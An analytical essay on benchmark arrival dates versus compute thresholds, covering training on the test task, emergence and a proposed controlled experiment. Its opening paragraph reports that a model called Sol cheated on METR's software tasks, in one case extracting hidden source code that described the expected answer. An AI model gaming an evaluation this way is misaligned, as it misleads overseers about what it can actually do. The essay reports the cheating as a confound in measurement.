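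The definition of a pass can also change the arrival date. When METR (2026) tested Sol on its software tasks, the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes would give some tasks an earlier arrival date without any gain in the skill they are meant to test.

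Systems may also succeed on a benchmark well before they succeed at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is short, and staff may have assigned messier tasks as the systems improved, but the gap is a reason to be careful about dating a capability from a benchmark.

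None of these records includes training compute, which is needed to convert arrival dates into compute thresholds. The leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, appear to have no public estimates of training compute. The jump from Sol to Astra could therefore come from a much larger training run, better training for unfamiliar games, or both. Estimates for open models are available, but those models may be trained differently.

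### Giving older and newer models the same preparation

If newer models do better only because their developers prepared them for the test, giving older models the same preparation should remove the newer models' lead. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests this with 56 open models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

They distinguish training on the test task from training on the test's own questions, which would be cheating. A developer can train on the test task by, for example, adding question-and-answer data to pre-training, as the developers of Qwen 1.5 did, or choosing the training mixture that gives the best benchmark scores, as those of Llama 3 and Gemma did. Reports of such practices became more common in late 2023, so the team divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023.

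It then fitted scores to pre-training compute with the formula

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and c_e is the logarithm of the compute at which scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at the same compute. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on the GSM8K maths problems.

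The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU, it used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. For GSM8K, it made three passes over about 600,000 maths examples (200 million tokens). By the 6ND formula, the maths training takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 0.03 per cent of the pre-training compute of Llama 2 7B.

After this preparation, the difference between older and newer models was about half a point on each test and not statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, often rising from chance to well above it. Qwen 1.5 had been clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model had scored at chance, but after preparation all three families followed similar trends.

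The team also recreated the lead deliberately by fine-tuning some of the older models and comparing them with unmodified copies. The fine-tuned models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the lead of the newer models. When the team then fine-tuned both groups, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the researchers compared the probabilities models gave to full answers, but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when models had to choose a lettered option. On MMLU, switching from lettered options to full answers reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Most of the lead came from handling the multiple-choice format better, which does not mean that newer models knew more.

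The adjustment worked less well on some harder tests.

| Test | Lead of newer models (points) | Size of gap after preparation (points) | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

The remaining gaps might come from real improvements in newer models or from differences between the preparation and the tests. Most of the multiple-choice examples used in preparation had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When the team removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the remaining gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The maths examples contained far fewer typeset equations than MATH Level 5.

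Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues need two assumptions to conclude that preparation caused the newer models' lead. The first is that fine-tuning after pre-training has a similar effect to the task practice that developers include in pre-training. The second is that the models get enough practice for further examples to make little difference, because otherwise the newer models would keep a head start. The researchers checked the first assumption by training a classifier to distinguish newer models from older ones using their compute and scores. On GSM8K, it was right 74 per cent of the time when the older models had not been fine-tuned, but did little better than chance when they had.

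The maths result is also less precise than the half-point gap suggests. In the team's causal analysis, the lead that preparation could not explain was 0.0 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2, so a real improvement of 5 or 6 points would be consistent with the estimate. On MMLU, the standard error was only 0.9 points.

### What happens to emergence

Equal preparation also changed how much compute models needed to score above chance. Snell and colleagues had found that fine-tuning makes this jump in scores happen earlier, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the size of the shift in FLOPs. The next table gives their estimates for the older models.

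| Examples used in preparation | MMLU: FLOPs at which scores leave chance | GSM8K: FLOPs at which scores leave chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| 320,000 | Not tested | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

On MMLU, training models on 64,000 examples before the test reduced the compute needed to beat chance by a factor of 23. A straight line fitted to scores against the logarithm of compute explained 95 per cent of the variation with this training and 63 per cent without it. Using the Brier score without this training had not removed the jump in scores.

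The same figures also show that preparation can make two tasks look less alike. GSM8K took 1.7 times as much compute as MMLU to beat chance without preparation, and 7.5 times as much when models were prepared with 64,000 examples for each task. The similar thresholds of the unprepared models had hidden this difference, perhaps because scores on both tasks could not rise until models learned what the test required.

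But 64,000 examples may not prepare a model equally well for both tasks, because learning to choose a lettered option could take far fewer examples than learning to write out a calculation. The GSM8K threshold was still falling at 320,000 examples, and by then it was only 2.3 times the MMLU threshold at 64,000. A fair comparison has to keep adding examples until they stop helping on both tasks.

Many professional tasks have no large set of examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to prepare models that needs only one sample from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This made the ranking of models on GSM8K much more consistent with their ranking on MathQA, another maths test. However, the models practise on the same questions they are scored on, and the method has not yet been shown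 to prepare models for legal or financial work that takes hours.

### The case that late tasks are harder

The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that don't rely on dates. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested the same facts in several formats throughout one training run, so the developer and the training recipe were also the same. The model became competent at completing a sentence after 70,000 steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at multiple-choice questions containing a negation after 868,000. For a model of fixed size trained on equal batches, the questions with a negation took nearly nine times as much compute as ordinary multiple choice.

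Better data also seems to save too little compute to explain the largest gaps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested a method that chooses web pages similar to benchmark questions. Across ten benchmarks, training on those pages took 2.1 times less compute than training on a strong existing dataset to reach the same performance, and 4.7 times less than training on unfiltered web text. If a task appears to need 225 times as much effective compute, savings of this size would leave most of the gap unexplained.

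Lack of interest is also an unlikely explanation, because computer use, law and finance are valuable markets and developers have had strong reasons to work on them. In the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models with more pre-training scored higher even after equal preparation, so preparation had not removed the advantage of scale.

However, none of this evidence comes from tasks matched for training data. Negated questions may be rarer in ordinary text than plain ones, and the model could handle true-or-false questions only at a later stage of the same training run, when it trained on longer texts. The ten benchmarks in the data experiment cover reading, common sense and general knowledge, for which the web already contains plenty of useful pages. The gain can be much larger when relevant data is almost absent, as in the Apple models trained only on C4, which scored at chance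 on code. Developers' interest in a task does not help much if they cannot record expert work or check whether the result is good.

### The case that late tasks only came later

The best support for this view comes from comparing models after equal preparation. After a small amount of practice, older models reached scores similar to those of newer models on MMLU and GSM8K for the same pre-training compute. Without that comparison, an observer in 2024 could have concluded that reaching those scores required new methods or more pre-training. Zhang and colleagues also found that the top maths scores at fixed pre-training compute rose over time, which fits this view.

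The record across domains is also consistent with this explanation. Computer use was two years behind software but improved about as fast, as one would expect if developers had started work on it later. Many failures involved clicking in the wrong place, and accurate clicking is a narrow skill that developers could train directly. The tasks on which models lag in judgement are those where nobody has an easy way to mark answers.

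But a higher threshold with the same rate of progress would also produce a parallel trend with a two-year lag. Fine-tuning lowered the MMLU threshold by a factor of 23, but models below about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs still scored at chance, and the tests were short questions. Nobody has shown that a few hundred million tokens of practice would let an older model complete eight hours of financial work.

For long tasks, a lack of data can create a need for compute. If no records of good work exist, a developer may have to generate them by letting models attempt the task. An attempt at a GDPx task with Claude Opus 5.5 costs an average of about $51, so sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 such tasks would cost about $8 million. The model would learn nothing from them in a domain where every attempt failed. Whether a task lacks data or compute therefore depends partly on whether the compute used to produce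 the data counts as training compute.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers can test whether a capability requires more compute or only arrived later by training models with one recipe at several scales and giving each type of task equally good data and preparation. Arrival dates then don't affect the compute thresholds, and researchers can compare the dates with the thresholds afterwards.

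The experiment would need these features:

- **Tasks.** About 20 types, half of which models mastered early and half late or not yet. They might range from factual recall to computer use and legal review. Researchers would choose the tasks and pass marks before training, write new questions, and include versions that take people a minute, ten minutes and an hour.
- **Scale.** Budgets of 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOPs, with three models at each to allow for luck. Every model would use the same architecture and the same rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens.
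- **Pre-training data.** An equal share of relevant text for each type of task. A second set of models would get a tenth of that share, to show how much each threshold depends on it.
- **Preparation.** Fine-tuning on increasing numbers of examples for each task until the score stops improving. Copies of each model would specialise in one task, so that practice on one could not interfere with another.
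- **Answering.** The same tools and harness, with scores at several token budgets.

One set of models would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Both sets would take about 6.7 × 10²⁴, or 18 per cent of the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. These figures exclude fine-tuning and the cost of collecting expert examples, which could be the larger expense for law or finance.

The main result would be the ratio of two thresholds at each level of preparation, d:

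$$R_{ij}(d) = \frac{T_i(d)}{T_j(d)}$$

This table shows two invented outcomes for legal review compared with programming.

| Preparation | Programming threshold (FLOPs) | Legal threshold if harder (FLOPs) | Legal threshold if only later (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²² | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²³ |
| 10,000 examples | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²² |
| Until scores stop improving | 10²¹ | 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10²¹ |

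In both cases, unprepared models need 50 times as much compute for legal review. As preparation increases, the ratio stays at 50 if legal review is harder and falls to 2 if it only came later. A real result could easily fall between 2 and 50, which would show how much of the original gap came from each cause.

With results for 20 tasks, researchers could also test the forecasters' general claim. Lateness is a useful sign of difficulty if tasks with later arrival dates have higher thresholds after full preparation, but not if the two orders are unrelated. Repeating part of the experiment with another architecture would show whether the order comes from the tasks or from the recipe.

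Matching the data would be the hardest part. Researchers could start with the method from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. It represents sample questions and ten million web documents as lists of numbers that capture their meaning, ranks the documents by similarity to the questions, and trains a small classifier to sort the rest of the web in the same way. This treats every task alike, but if no good text exists for a task, researchers would have to commission it.

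The same work shows that the best amount of filtering changes with scale. Models did best when trained on the top 3 per cent of the data at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and on the top 30 per cent at 10²³ FLOPs. A fixed filter would therefore put either the small models or the large ones at a disadvantage and distort the slopes. Targeting particular benchmarks also made models worse at other tasks, which is another reason to include every type of task in one mixture.

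If every model still failed a task after full preparation, the experiment would give only a lower limit on the task's threshold. Easier versions of the task would help estimate it, as would Snell and colleagues' method of extrapolating from the effect of fine-tuning.

A smaller version could start with existing models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to fine-tune their 56 models, which is within reach of many research groups. Applying the same method to computer use or document review would show whether models with known compute can catch up on those tasks after equal practice, as they did on multiple-choice questions and school maths. It would not, however, control the pre-training data.
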